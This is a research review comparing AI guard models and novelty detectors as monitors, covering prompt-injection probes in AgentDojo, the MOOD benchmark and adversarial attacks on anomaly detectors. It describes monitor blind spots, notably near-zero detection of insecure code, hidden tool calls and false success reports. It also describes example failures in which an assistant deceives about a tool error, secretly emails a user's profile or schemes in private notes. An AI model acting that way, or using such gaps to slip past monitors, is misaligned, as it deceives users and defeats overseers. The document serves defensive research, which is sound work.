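Guard models can be quite good at accepting harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard rejected 2.2% of 1,000 such prompts from OR-Bench, compared with 1.4% of 805 ordinary prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a newer guard model that wrongly flagged 4.0% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, with an F1 score of 95.3%. The model's training data came from a collection other than XSTest.

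Detectors that look for deviations can also get better at telling unusual inputs from harmful ones. *SelfGuard* (2026) presents a detector for jailbreaks that combine text and images, and tests it on several sets of 218 harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. The detector flagged 15 of the role-play prompts, while a rival detector, JailDAM, flagged 74. It did worse on harmless prompts with risky wording, flagging 40 of them.

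Some benchmarks treat unusual prompts as harmful. When Ganguly and colleagues tested Trust the Typical on WildGuardMix, the larger collection that includes WildGuardTest, they counted a prompt as harmful if it was labelled "harmful" or marked as adversarial in form. Under this rule, a guard model that correctly let through a harmless but adversarially worded prompt would be marked wrong. Scored this way, the detector's FPR@95 on the human-labelled part was about 37%, compared with 77% for PolyGuard.

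### Style or harm

The difference between toxic posts and harmful requests suggests that Trust the Typical may partly detect style. Its safe examples were instructions and conversations with an assistant. Most of the toxic examples were social-media posts or comments, and RealToxicityPrompts contains fragments of web text. Even a friendly post about football looks unlike a request to summarize an article, so a detector could separate the safe examples from the toxic ones without detecting toxicity.

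A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that a detector's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of four groups, with these averages:

| Average score | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0 | 0.5 |
| Social-media post | 4 | 4.5 |

Style adds 4 to the score and harm adds only 0.5. When two groups have the same spread, the AUROC depends only on the distance between their averages:

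$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Comparing harmful posts with harmless instructions, as the toxicity benchmarks do, gives an AUROC of 0.999. Comparing harmful posts with harmless posts, or harmful instructions with harmless instructions, gives 0.64. With a threshold that flags 5% of harmless instructions, the detector would flag 99.8% of harmful posts and 99.1% of harmless ones, which would make it unusable for moderating a social network.

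The published results somewhat fit this pattern, with AUROCs as high as 0.99 on posts and as low as 0.58 on requests, but they don't prove that style is the cause. Harm and style are also hard to separate completely because slurs and insults are part of both.

Other results in the paper have the same weakness. Trust the Typical had an FPR@95 below 1% on violations of field-specific rules for both computer code and human resources, while every guard model was above 70%. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content has a consistent geometric signature. But the safe prompts were again general ones, and the test included no harmless questions about, for example, how to handle a complaint against a manager. Such questions might look just as unusual as the violations did.

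One version of Ganguly and colleagues' detector had an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982 on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages. They take this as evidence that harm has the same signature in every language. But a detector could produce equally steady results by responding mainly to differences between the collections that the toxic and harmless prompts came from. Testing it on harmless prompts from the same source as the toxic ones, in each language, would help show which explanation is right. This check is particularly important because another novelty detector flagged nearly all of Feng and colleagues' harmless Swahili conversations.

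The best evidence against the style explanation comes from HILL, a method that rewrites harmful requests as innocent-looking questions from a learner. Ganguly and colleagues fitted their detector to 1,250 safe prompts from Dolly, one of their instruction datasets, and tested it on 250 more and on 46 HILL attacks. The AUROC was 0.98, and the FPR@95 corresponds to missing only two of the 46 attacks, even though they were meant to look ordinary. However, a single method produced all 46, so they probably share a recognizable style. The test included no harmless questions in that style, such as a real chemistry student might ask.

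A fairer test would compare harmful and harmless inputs from the same source. OffensEval, Davidson and Civil Comments include posts that people judged inoffensive, so a first test needs no new data. A researcher would fit the detector to safe instructions as before, set the threshold on held-out instructions, and then measure what share of the offensive and inoffensive posts it flags. The detector would be responding to harm if it flagged 98% of the offensive posts and 5% of the others, but to style if it flagged 98% of both. The researcher would have to score both kinds of post in similar batches, because batches affect the detector's scores.

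The researcher could then vary style and harm independently by rewriting each message in the other style, turning offensive posts into polite instructions and safe instructions into posts. Because rewriting itself leaves traces in the text, the researcher should also rewrite the originals in their existing style. The change in a message's score between the two styles would measure the effect of style, and the difference in score between harmful and harmless messages in the same style would measure the effect of harm.

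The difference between unusual and harmful inputs matters less for products with a narrow purpose. The owner of a mathematics tutoring product may be happy to reject a harmless request for a recipe. When Ganguly and colleagues used mathematics problems as normal data and topics such as philosophy and cooking as abnormal data, nearly every method, including simple ones, separated the two well.

### The same fault in detectors trained on attacks

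A detector trained on labelled attacks may not learn what makes them harmful, because it can rely on anything that separates them from the harmless examples in its training data. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (October 2026), Kale and Vishwanath demonstrated this for probes that protect AI agents from indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email or a bill. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It can screen each text the agent retrieves and send suspicious ones to a slower second check.

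Kale and Vishwanath used AgentDojo, a simulation of banking, office, Slack and travel applications, to collect about 23,000 agent runs for each of six open models. Developers usually train a probe to detect injections on attacked runs alone, using the moments just after the agent reads an injection as positive examples and the other moments as negative ones. Because injections tend to arrive at predictable points and make the retrieved text longer, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, without the texts' content. In familiar applications, it reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, almost as high as the probes' 0.97 to 1.00.

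They then built harmless cases that matched the attacks. In one banking task, a user asks the agent to pay a bill that contains a formatted block of text, presented as a message from the user, with an order to transfer money to someone else. The "clean twin" is the same point in the task without the block. The "look-alike" keeps the block and its formatting but replaces the order with a notice that a planning review has moved to Friday. In a third case, the bill contains a harmless instruction meant for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

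The table gives the median share flagged across the six models at the default threshold. The improved probe was trained on the usual data plus clean twins and look-alikes, but not on harmless instructions to human readers.

| Test case (% flagged) | Usual training, familiar applications | Matched examples added, familiar applications | Usual training, new applications | Matched examples added, new applications |
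|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Harmless look-alike | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| Attack without its formatting | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |

The usual probe flagged most harmless cases, even though its AUROC in the usual test was close to perfect. Kale and Vishwanath also changed the type of classifier, but changing the data made most of the difference. With the new classifier and the usual data, the probe still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications. A filter that read only the retrieved text, not the model's activations, also flagged 81% of look-alikes after the usual training, but 4% after training with the matched examples.

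Clean training examples helped most when they closely matched the test inputs. Adding clean twins to the usual data lowered false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation lowered them only to 45%. Clean twins hardly reduced false alarms on look-alikes, which stayed at 89%. In familiar applications, the improved probe also flagged 49% of harmless notices written in two attack formats for which it had seen no harmless examples, such as text that starts with "TODO:".

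If 1% of retrieved texts carried attacks, the usual probe at its default threshold would send about 315,000 of every million texts to the second check in familiar applications, and the improved one about 74,000. At one second per check, those checks would take 88 and 21 hours. In new applications, the improved probe caught fewer of the attacks that had fooled the agent, 74% compared with 87% for the usual probe, when the threshold was set to flag 1% of the application's own normal texts.

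A developer with labelled attacks can thus train a detector on pairs of inputs that share a style but differ in harm, so that style no longer helps to separate them. With only normal data, a developer can add just the harmless half of each pair, which reduces false alarms but leaves no attacks in training to stop the detector from accepting the harmful half too. In the simple model of posts and instructions, adding harmless posts to the normal data could leave an AUROC of only about 0.64 for detecting harmful ones. The OR-Bench result is more encouraging, so the drop in detection probably depends on how well the encoders separate harmful prompts from similar harmless ones.

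Matched examples also have limits. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on harmless prompts about security. One detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of the harmless prompts that came from public collections. They chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so the rate would be lower in normal use. For the three detectors they trained themselves, no threshold gave both an F1 score of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10% or less on these prompts.

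Adding difficult harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts written in a similar way. Most false alarms on prompts from public collections remained, and adding more of these examples didn't help. Shire and Kim did not test whether training on examples from those same collections would have removed the remaining false alarms. A detector trained on attacks can therefore encounter unseen kinds of harmless input as well as unseen kinds of attack, and collecting more attacks doesn't help it handle the harmless inputs.

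## Do safety classifiers and novelty detectors catch different failures?

Running a guard model and a novelty detector together is only worthwhile if they miss different failures. If each misses 60% of new failures, a system that raises an alarm when either does will miss between 20% and 60%, depending on how much their misses overlap. The most direct evidence of this overlap comes from MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), the benchmark that Feng and colleagues released in May 2026 and used for their Swahili test.

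### How the benchmark works

Feng and colleagues trained their own guard models on a dataset that used prompts from hh-rlhf and excluded seven kinds of failure, to be sure of testing on new failures.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | A user asks how to sabotage an airliner's navigation, in a simple letter cipher |
| Deception about missing tools | The tool for creating a playlist returns an error, and the assistant reports success |
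| Hidden tool calls | Asked whether 17 is prime, the assistant also emails the user's profile to someone |
| Insecure code | The assistant writes a database query that an intruder could hijack |
| Scheming | The assistant's private notes plan to steer an angry driver into danger |
| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant congratulates a user who claims to have murdered 13 people |
| Controlling behaviour | The assistant encourages a user to lie and make a scene to get a refund |

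Only the jailbreaks are attacks by a user. In the other six, the assistant itself misbehaves, so MOOD tests unseen failures in a wider sense than the network experiments did.

To check that these failures were new, Feng and colleagues had a language model judge whether conversations fitted a description of each one. The model found matches in 98.0% of the jailbreak test set but only 2.9% of the guard models' training data. Controlling behaviour was the least clearly new, with matches in 7.8% of the training data, although they attributed most such matches to the judge's mistakes.

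Each method's threshold lets through 99% of familiar, safe conversations. To combine a guard model with a novelty detector, the researchers add their scores:

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{novelty}}(x)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is needed because Mahalanobis distances typically run from 50 to 100, while the guard models' scores are much smaller. Feng and colleagues choose the largest $\lambda$ that does not lower the detection rate on familiar unsafe conversations, so they use none of the held-out failures to set it. When they add two detectors, they put the two novelty scores on a common scale and average them.

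Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the threshold is 7. A conversation with a guard score of −2 and a distance of 60 has a combined score of 4 and passes. Another with the same guard score but a distance of 100 has a combined score of 8 and sets off an alarm solely because it is more unusual.

### What the combinations caught

The table shows the share of unsafe conversations caught by monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters.

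| Failure (% caught) | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
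| Controlling behaviour | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Published average | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Average of the seven held-out kinds | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

Feng and colleagues present their averages as detection rates for unfamiliar failures, but the figures match only if familiar failures are counted as an eighth group. The last row excludes that group, which lowers the guard model's average from 38.8% to 31.3% and the best combination's from 45.7% to 39.2%. The correction lowers every method's average but increases the gain from adding both detectors from 6.9 to 7.9 percentage points. In the earlier example of 100 attacks among 100,000 inputs, about 4% of alarms would still be real if the system caught 39 attacks instead of 45.

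The top two methods swap places on the MOOD Bench leaderboard because it lists the guard model with Mahalanobis distance as catching 17.4% of deception about missing tools instead of 2.7%. This raises that method's published average to 46.7%, just above the 46.5% for both detectors together.

The jailbreak results are good evidence that the two kinds of score respond to different things. At least 23.7% of the jailbreaks got past the guard model when it was used alone but were flagged when its score was combined with the other two. Adding more guard models would not have had the same effect. When Feng and colleagues trained five and took the highest score, the published average fell to 37.1%, because the five gave nearly the same scores.

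No method caught even 20% of the insecure code or of either kind of deception about tools. In the paper's main results, a general model prompted to rate conversations against a list of rules had the highest detection rate for any of these three failures, catching 14.7% of hidden tool calls.

### Why each score helps where it does

Perplexity averages over a whole conversation, so it responds most to failures that run through the whole text. Suppose a conversation has 200 tokens, each with a log-probability of −2, which gives a perplexity of 7.4. If 100 of those tokens are lavish flattery, at −4 each, the perplexity rises to 20.1. If only five tokens are odd, such as the name of the wrong tool, it rises only to 8.6, even at −8 each. Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in individual tokens: many were surprising in a sycophantic reply, but very few were when an assistant answered a request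 for pizza by calling a mortgage calculator.

For Mahalanobis distance, Feng and colleagues plotted the internal activations of a larger guard model, based on Qwen2.5-32B, along the directions in which they varied most. Familiar conversations lay roughly on a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophancy and controlling behaviour also lay near that line, and the detector added little for them. Insecure code and deception about tools lay further away, and Feng and colleagues report the largest relative improvements for these.

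Those relative improvements start from almost nothing. With this model, detection of insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, and detection of hidden tool calls from 0% to 0.4%. Detection of jailbreaks rose far more in absolute terms, from 32.0% to 54.2%. Evidently, conversations can look unusual on a plot without standing out from the strangest 1% of safe conversations.

The activations may also lack the necessary information. An insecure program can differ from a secure one in a single line, and training a guard model on harmful conversations would do little to make it represent that difference. Feng and colleagues note that a model can lose distinctions that did not matter in its training. *Position*, a critique of novelty detection published on Capital One's research site, extends this objection to any detector that relies on the features of a classifier trained only on familiar classes.

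Guard models and novelty detectors therefore both tend to miss harm that looks ordinary. Ming and colleagues found the same problem with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains only when its novelty detector fires. The detector did not fire on misinformation about territorial sovereignty or physical dangers, so the guard model never adapted. AdaptiveGuard's F1 score on the territorial misinformation was 18.80, while Sangfor's model reached 98.98 after training on examples of it.

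### How much normal data contribute on their own

MOOD's Mahalanobis detector relies indirectly on unsafe examples as well as normal ones. The researchers fit its average and covariance to safe conversations, but measure distance in the activations of a guard model trained on labelled unsafe ones. The MOOD Bench software also uses the trained guard model to calculate the distance, and it loads a separate language model to calculate perplexity.

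In an appendix, Feng and colleagues applied Mahalanobis distance to activations from the original Gemma model, before any safety training of their own. The average for the seven held-out kinds rose from 31.3% to between 32.0% and 32.7%, depending on how they summarized the tokens. With the guard model's activations at the last token, it rose to 38.1%. Nearly all of the gain from Mahalanobis distance therefore depends on a representation shaped partly by labelled examples of harm.

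The last token is a sensible choice, because the guard model makes its decision there. But the other two ways of summarizing its activations gave only 31.9% and 33.4%. If the researchers picked the last token because of these results, the 38.1% is probably somewhat too high.

Perplexity comes closer to a detector trained only on normal data. Feng and colleagues trained that language model further on safe conversations only, and adding its score raised the average to 36.3%. That 5-point gain is MOOD's best evidence that normal data can supply something a guard model lacks, though the language model's original training data surely included harmful text.

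The MOOD paper and its appendix don't give results for Mahalanobis distance or perplexity alone. The only novelty score they report alone comes from asking a general model how certain it is that a conversation is acceptable, not from fitting a detector to normal data. This method caught 7.1% of held-out failures with Gemma 2 9B, 18.9% with Qwen2.5-32B and under 1% with each of the other four models. The published results therefore don't show how many failures a fitted detector would catch by itself, or how many of those the guard model would also catch. The benchmark's software saves a score for every conversation, so a researcher could count both without designing a new experiment.

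Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tested novelty detectors alone. For each of six language models, they fitted detectors to about 206,000 safe examples, then tested them on toxic language, requests for harmful content and a mixture of adversarial attacks. Their own methods use a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's activations into a long list of features, nearly all zero for any given input. A typical list has 16,384 features, with about 100 active.

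The simpler of the two methods groups the safe examples into clusters and keeps only the features that are most often active. It then scores a new input by

$$s(x)=\lVert m\odot(z(x)-\mu_c)\rVert_1$$

where $z(x)$ is the input's list of features, $\mu_c$ is the centre of the nearest cluster, and $m$ sets the discarded features to zero. The score is the sum of the remaining differences. The idea is that similar inputs share most of their active features, so within a cluster the detector has far fewer dimensions to cover. In one model, about 22 directions were enough to account for 90% of the variation within a typical cluster.

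For each model, the next table compares the best of seven novelty detectors with a probe trained on labelled unsafe examples, both at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Language model | Best novelty detector (% caught) | Supervised probe (% caught) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 35.9 | 87.6 |
| Ministral 8B | 69.4 | 96.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 45.7 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.9 | 95.7 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 72.5 | 94.8 |
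| Gemma 4 26B | 64.2 | 94.2 |

Even the best detectors caught far fewer unsafe responses than the probe, at five times the false-positive rate used in MOOD. The comparison favours the probe, which Chen and colleagues include as an upper bound and did not test on held-out kinds of harm. But it also makes the detectors look better than they would in practice, because the best method varies among four, and a developer with only safe data could not tell which to choose.

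### Larger guard models and more varied training data

A developer could instead use the extra computation to run a bigger guard model. Feng and colleagues report that adding novelty detection improves detection more than using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. On average across the seven held-out kinds, this is true of the Qwen2.5 models but not the Gemma 2 models.

| Family | Small guard model | Small guard model with both detectors | Large guard model |
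|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 32 billion parameters) | 21.5% | 29.9% | 28.5% |
| Gemma 2 (2 and 27 billion parameters) | 21.4% | 27.4% | 32.9% |

The Qwen result is still useful. Calculating perplexity takes a second small model, but the two small models together have about a tenth of the large guard model's parameters. The small models together caught more of the scheming (43.3% compared with 24.8%), while the large model caught more of the controlling behaviour (86.3% compared with 74.2%).

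Detectors can improve even large guard models. Adding both detectors to the largest Qwen guard model raised its average from 28.5% to 37.0%. For the largest Gemma model, the average rose only from 32.9% to 33.3%. Feng and colleagues suspect that the settings they used for every model did not suit this one. The combined scores were so close to the guard model's own that the rule for choosing $\lambda$ may have given the detectors almost no weight.

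Commercial guard models also train on many more kinds of failure than MOOD's did, and enough variety might make novelty detectors unnecessary. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained new guard models on the original data plus one of the seven held-out sets, and measured how well each model caught failures in the other six. They also trained models on six of the sets and tested each model on the seventh.

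Some of the sets in the second test resemble each other, so a model trained on hidden tool calls may do better on missing tools simply because both involve tools. The researchers therefore compared the share of failures caught by one model trained on all six extra sets with a "union", the share caught by at least one of six models each trained on a single extra set. The union benefits from similar sets too, so if the model trained on all six does better, the variety itself must have helped.

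| Held-out failure (% caught) | Original guard model | Original with both detectors | Union | Trained on the six other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 70.0 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.7 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 2.2 | 23.5 | 40.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 51.4 | 58.4 | 81.6 |
| Sycophancy | 49.9 | 59.9 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
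| Controlling behaviour | 82.7 | 89.7 | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| Average | 31.3 | 39.2 | 47.0 | 51.8 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with only some failures, mainly scheming and hidden tool calls, and that developers should not rely on it alone. The conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison puts the varied model at a disadvantage. Each of the six models in the union is allowed to flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they can flag up to 6%, while the varied model is allowed only 1%.

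The table also supports the conclusion that training on more kinds of failure helps more than adding novelty detectors, though the researchers do not draw it. Training on six more kinds of failure raised average detection of the seventh by 20.5 points, compared with 7.9 for adding both detectors. Varied training helped more for all six models, with gains of 11 to 21 points, compared with at most 9 from the two detectors. Part of this advantage comes from similarity between test sets. Without the two kinds of deception about tools, the Gemma 2 9B averages are 58.3% for varied training and 54.3% for the detectors, and scheming accounts for most of the remaining difference.

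Varied training requires collecting related failures first, whereas the detectors use only the original training data. The detectors also did better on jailbreaks, at 70.0% compared with 61.2%. Feng and colleagues report no test of adding the detectors to the varied guard model, so it is unclear how much of the detectors' benefit would remain in a commercial system already trained on many kinds of harm.

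### The cost of unfamiliar but harmless conversations

The 1% false-positive rate applies only to familiar conversations. On the harmless Swahili conversations, adding Mahalanobis distance to the guard model raised the rate from zero to 98.4%, while adding perplexity instead raised it to 10.9%.

If 1% of harmless traffic were this unfamiliar, Mahalanobis distance would roughly double the overall false-positive rate, to about 2%. A developer willing to accept that rate could instead lower the guard model's own threshold. The guard model alone has a published average of 44.1% at a 2% false-positive rate, almost the same as the combination's 44.8%. Perplexity would do better, because it would raise the overall rate only to about 1.1% while keeping its published average of 43.1%.

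The detectors also help less when fewer false alarms are allowed. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, adding both raised the published average only from 33.7% to 35.5%.

Adding 20 Swahili examples to the Mahalanobis detector's training data cut its false alarms on the language to 7.6% but left the published average unchanged at 44.8%. So few examples are probably enough because the detector scales distances using a covariance matrix, which a few extreme examples can change substantially. Suppose the detector trains on 10,000 conversations, familiar conversations have a distance of about 60, and Swahili shifts the activations by 50 standard deviations in one direction. A Swahili conversation then has a distance of $\sqrt{60^2+50^2}$, or about 78. Adding 20 Swahili examples raises the variance in that direction about sixfold, which reduces the distance to about 63, close to that of a familiar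 conversation.

By the same arithmetic, the repair would also remove most of the strangeness that Swahili adds to harmful conversations. Feng and colleagues tested only harmless Swahili conversations, so the unchanged average does not show whether the repaired detector would still detect a dangerous request in Swahili. After the repair, detecting such requests depends mostly on the guard model, and its zero false alarms could mean either that it can tell harmful Swahili from harmless or that it flags nothing in the language.

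Chen and colleagues found a similar problem and remedy. When they added two unfamiliar kinds of harmless text to their test, the AUROC of their simpler method fell from 0.915 to 0.386 on Qwen3 8B, so it ranked harmless inputs as stranger than harmful ones more often than not. They then adjusted the scores within each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data. The AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.986 across the six models, slightly better than the supervised probe on most of them. But the labelled examples came from the same sources as the test data, so the test no longer measured performance on unseen kinds of harmful or harmless text.

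Both repairs require someone to know which unfamiliar inputs to add, and the detector keeps flagging those inputs until then. Its alarms can help staff notice them, but Sangfor's review covers only clusters of at least 30 conversations, so it would miss some harmless ones. If 500 harmless but unfamiliar conversations arrived in 50 clusters of ten, none would be reviewed. A system that blocked conversations for novelty alone would keep turning those users away.

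Ming and colleagues report that they learn of new categories of harm mainly from customers, such as the bank that pointed out the gambling requests. They added the clustering to find categories that nobody had named. Once staff confirmed a gap, the system could usually close it without further help, as it did for 14 of 15 new threats between April and June 2026. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. Two rounds of retraining failed to stop it because the models that generate Sangfor's examples are weak in such languages.

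## Can a novelty detector withstand an attacker who targets it?

An attacker who knows about a detector can search for harmful inputs that it accepts, so a detection rate measured on a fixed set of attacks is a poor guide to whether that search would succeed. Suppose a detector flags 99% of harmful inputs of some kind. A single input of that kind, chosen at random, has a 1% chance of getting through. But an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one input that gets through, which they can then reuse.

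Ganguly and colleagues prove a result that depends on this distinction. As safe examples accumulate, the average of their precision feature approaches 1 for safe prompts and $1-\alpha$ for harmful ones, where $\alpha$ is the share of harmful prompts outside the region that safe prompts occupy. But an attacker can partly control $\alpha$. If every harmful prompt falls inside the safe region, $\alpha$ is zero and the feature no longer separates the two groups. Their detector caught nearly all of the innocent-looking HILL questions, but HILL predates the detector, so nobody could have designed it to evade that detector.

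A novelty detector trained only on normal data is still vulnerable to attack because it learns its boundary from a limited number of examples. It will accept some inputs that no normal user would send, just as the small autoencoder described earlier accepted the point (10, 10).

A novelty detector's score can also be very sensitive to small changes in the input. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a small colour image, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every value by 8/255 of its range, which is hard to see, can move the score by 0.96. If the scores of normal and abnormal images typically differ by less than that, an attacker can make many abnormal images pass as normal.

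### One-class detectors under attack

*Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (Lo, Oza and Patel, 2021) tested seven detectors against eight attacks on five image and video datasets. All seven used autoencoders, which score an image by how badly they rebuild it. The attacks made small changes that raised the scores of normal images and lowered those of abnormal ones.

None of the detectors withstood an attacker who targeted them. A standard attack cut the simplest detector's AUROC from 0.964 to 0.051 on handwritten digits and from 0.550, barely better than guessing, to 0.034 on CIFAR-10. Defences borrowed from image classification helped only somewhat. Adversarial training raised the AUROC under attack to 0.357 on digits and 0.145 on CIFAR-10. The best borrowed defence on digits, which is meant to clean each image before scoring it, reached 0.504.

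The test behind these figures was severe because the attack altered every image, including the normal ones. An attacker usually can't alter other people's inputs. Suppose normal scores average 0 and abnormal scores average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker can shift any score by 1.5. The AUROC is 0.92 before the attack, 0.64 if the attacker alters only abnormal inputs, and 0.24 if the attacker alters normal inputs too.

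Lo and colleagues also ran the attack on each group separately. The table gives the AUROC on handwritten digits, including for PrincipaLS, their own defence.

| Images altered | No defence | Adversarial training | PrincipaLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.964 | 0.961 | 0.973 |
| Normal and abnormal | 0.051 | 0.357 | 0.706 |
| Normal only | 0.167 | 0.745 | 0.905 |
| Abnormal only | 0.939 | 0.753 | 0.881 |

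The last row matters most if an attacker wants an abnormal image to pass as normal, and the undefended detector did best there. Adversarial training made evasion easier. The training data contained only normal images, so adversarial training could search only for changes that cause false alarms. Training against those changes made the detector less likely to flag altered images, apparently including abnormal ones.

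The undefended detector's AUROC of 0.939 is limited evidence of robustness. On CIFAR-10, altering only the abnormal images lowered its AUROC from 0.550 to 0.332. A detector can also miss nearly all attacked inputs and still have an AUROC above 0.5. In the example with average scores of 0 and 2, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate catches 37% of abnormal inputs before the attack. When only the abnormal inputs are attacked, it catches 3% of them, and its AUROC is 0.64.

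Keeping the detector secret gave uneven protection. When Lo and colleagues prepared the changes on a different detector, the AUROC fell only to 0.790 on digits but to 0.227 on CIFAR-10.

### Restricting what the detector can represent

PrincipaLS limits what can pass through the middle of the autoencoder. The encoder turns an image into a grid of 16 positions, each holding a list of apparently 512 numbers. PrincipaLS first replaces each list with a single number, which measures how far the list extends in one learned direction. It then describes the resulting grid of 16 numbers as a mixture of eight learned patterns. The decoder has to rebuild the image from eight numbers, one for the amount of each pattern.

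The direction and the patterns come from normal images and stay fixed after training, so an attacker can influence only the eight numbers. A detector trained on pictures of the digit 8 will tend to rebuild an altered 3 as an 8. The rebuilt image looks very different from the altered 3, so the error is large and the detector flags the input. The method also includes adversarial training on normal images.

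Such a drastic restriction works because a novelty detector needs to represent only normal data, whereas a classifier has to keep the information that separates all its classes. When Lo and colleagues added PrincipaLS to a CIFAR-10 classifier, its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.0% to 36.0%. Its accuracy under attack was 30.6%, compared with 51.2% for ordinary adversarial training.

When every image was altered, PrincipaLS beat the borrowed defences on all five datasets under the standard attack, but its AUROC was still below 0.25 on three of them. Two attacks designed with knowledge of PrincipaLS did no more damage than the standard one, which is mildly encouraging, although its designers also created both attacks.

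The method was also weaker when normal data were more varied. Its AUROC under attack was 0.412 with two digits as the normal class instead of one. The variety probably makes it easier for an attacker's inputs to pass as normal. In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) address a similar concern about medical data, where differences between patients can obscure an attack. They train detectors on the patients with more regular readings and add adversarial examples from those patients as outliers. They report that this catches more attacks and largely preserves precision.

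### Adversarial training without real anomalies

Lo and colleagues' results suggest that adversarial training needs abnormal examples as well as normal ones. In *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) make the abnormal examples from normal data. Their method, COBRA, applies at least two severe distortions to a normal image in random order, such as shuffling its pieces, blurring it heavily or pasting part of it elsewhere.

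Some distorted images still look normal. A rotated screw, for example, is still a good screw. COBRA therefore fits a density model to the normal images and keeps a distorted image only if the model assigns it a lower likelihood than at least 95% of the normal images. Otherwise it applies new distortions. The images it keeps are called pseudo-anomalies.

The detector then trains on both groups. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are lightly edited copies of an image, $\tilde{x}$ is its pseudo-anomaly, and $s$ measures how similar two images' representations are, the main part of the loss is

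$$-\ln\frac{e^{s(x_1,x_2)/t}-e^{s(x_1,\tilde{x})/t}}{\sum_k e^{s(x_1,x_k)/t}}$$

where $t$ is a constant and the sum runs over $x_2$ and the other images in the batch. Lowering this loss pulls the two copies together and pushes the image away from its distorted version. Standard contrastive training lacks the subtracted term and pushes all different images apart equally, including pairs of normal ones, which can narrow the gap between normal and abnormal. Before each update, a search finds small changes that raise the loss, as in the min-max training of classifiers. In use, the detector scores an image by its similarity to the nearest normal training image.

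The next table shows what each part contributes on MVTecAD, a collection of photographs of manufactured objects and materials, some with defects. The attack altered both normal and defective images.

| Version of COBRA | AUROC, unaltered images | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.891 | 0.751 |
| Without filtering the pseudo-anomalies | 0.760 | 0.682 |
| Without pseudo-anomalies | 0.576 | 0.108 |
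| Without adversarial training | 0.952 | 0.058 |

The detector needed both pseudo-anomalies and the search in training to withstand attack. In the last row, a detector trained on pseudo-anomalies without the search was just as easy to fool. Mirzaei and colleagues attribute the weakness of novelty detectors to the lack of anomalies in their training data, but this result shows that can't be the whole explanation.

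Related methods have since adapted the idea. *PatchGuard* (2025) controls where in the image it places each distortion, so that the model can also learn to locate defects. *FrameShield* (2025) applies adversarial training to video and argues that wrong labels do more harm in this kind of training than in ordinary training, because the search for attacks amplifies the mistake. This may partly explain why COBRA's filter helps.

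### What the 26.1% improvement measures

The paper on COBRA reports a "26.1% improvement in robust detection", which is a gain of 26.1 percentage points in average AUROC under attack across ten image collections, from 0.397 for the best earlier method to 0.658 for COBRA. It doesn't mean COBRA catches 26.1% more anomalies. Even on MVTecAD, where COBRA had one of its better results, catching 95% of defects under attack meant flagging 36.8% of normal images, compared with 18.5% without an attack.

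Some of the published figures are also implausibly high. On handwritten digits, COBRA's AUROC was 0.928 on unaltered images and 0.964 under attack. An attacker can always leave an image unaltered, so an attack that finds the worst changes can't improve the detector's results. Either the attack missed more damaging changes or the table contains an error. Capping that figure at 0.928 would barely lower the average, and several other attacks gave similar results on most datasets. Still, the true worst-case AUROC may be lower than reported.

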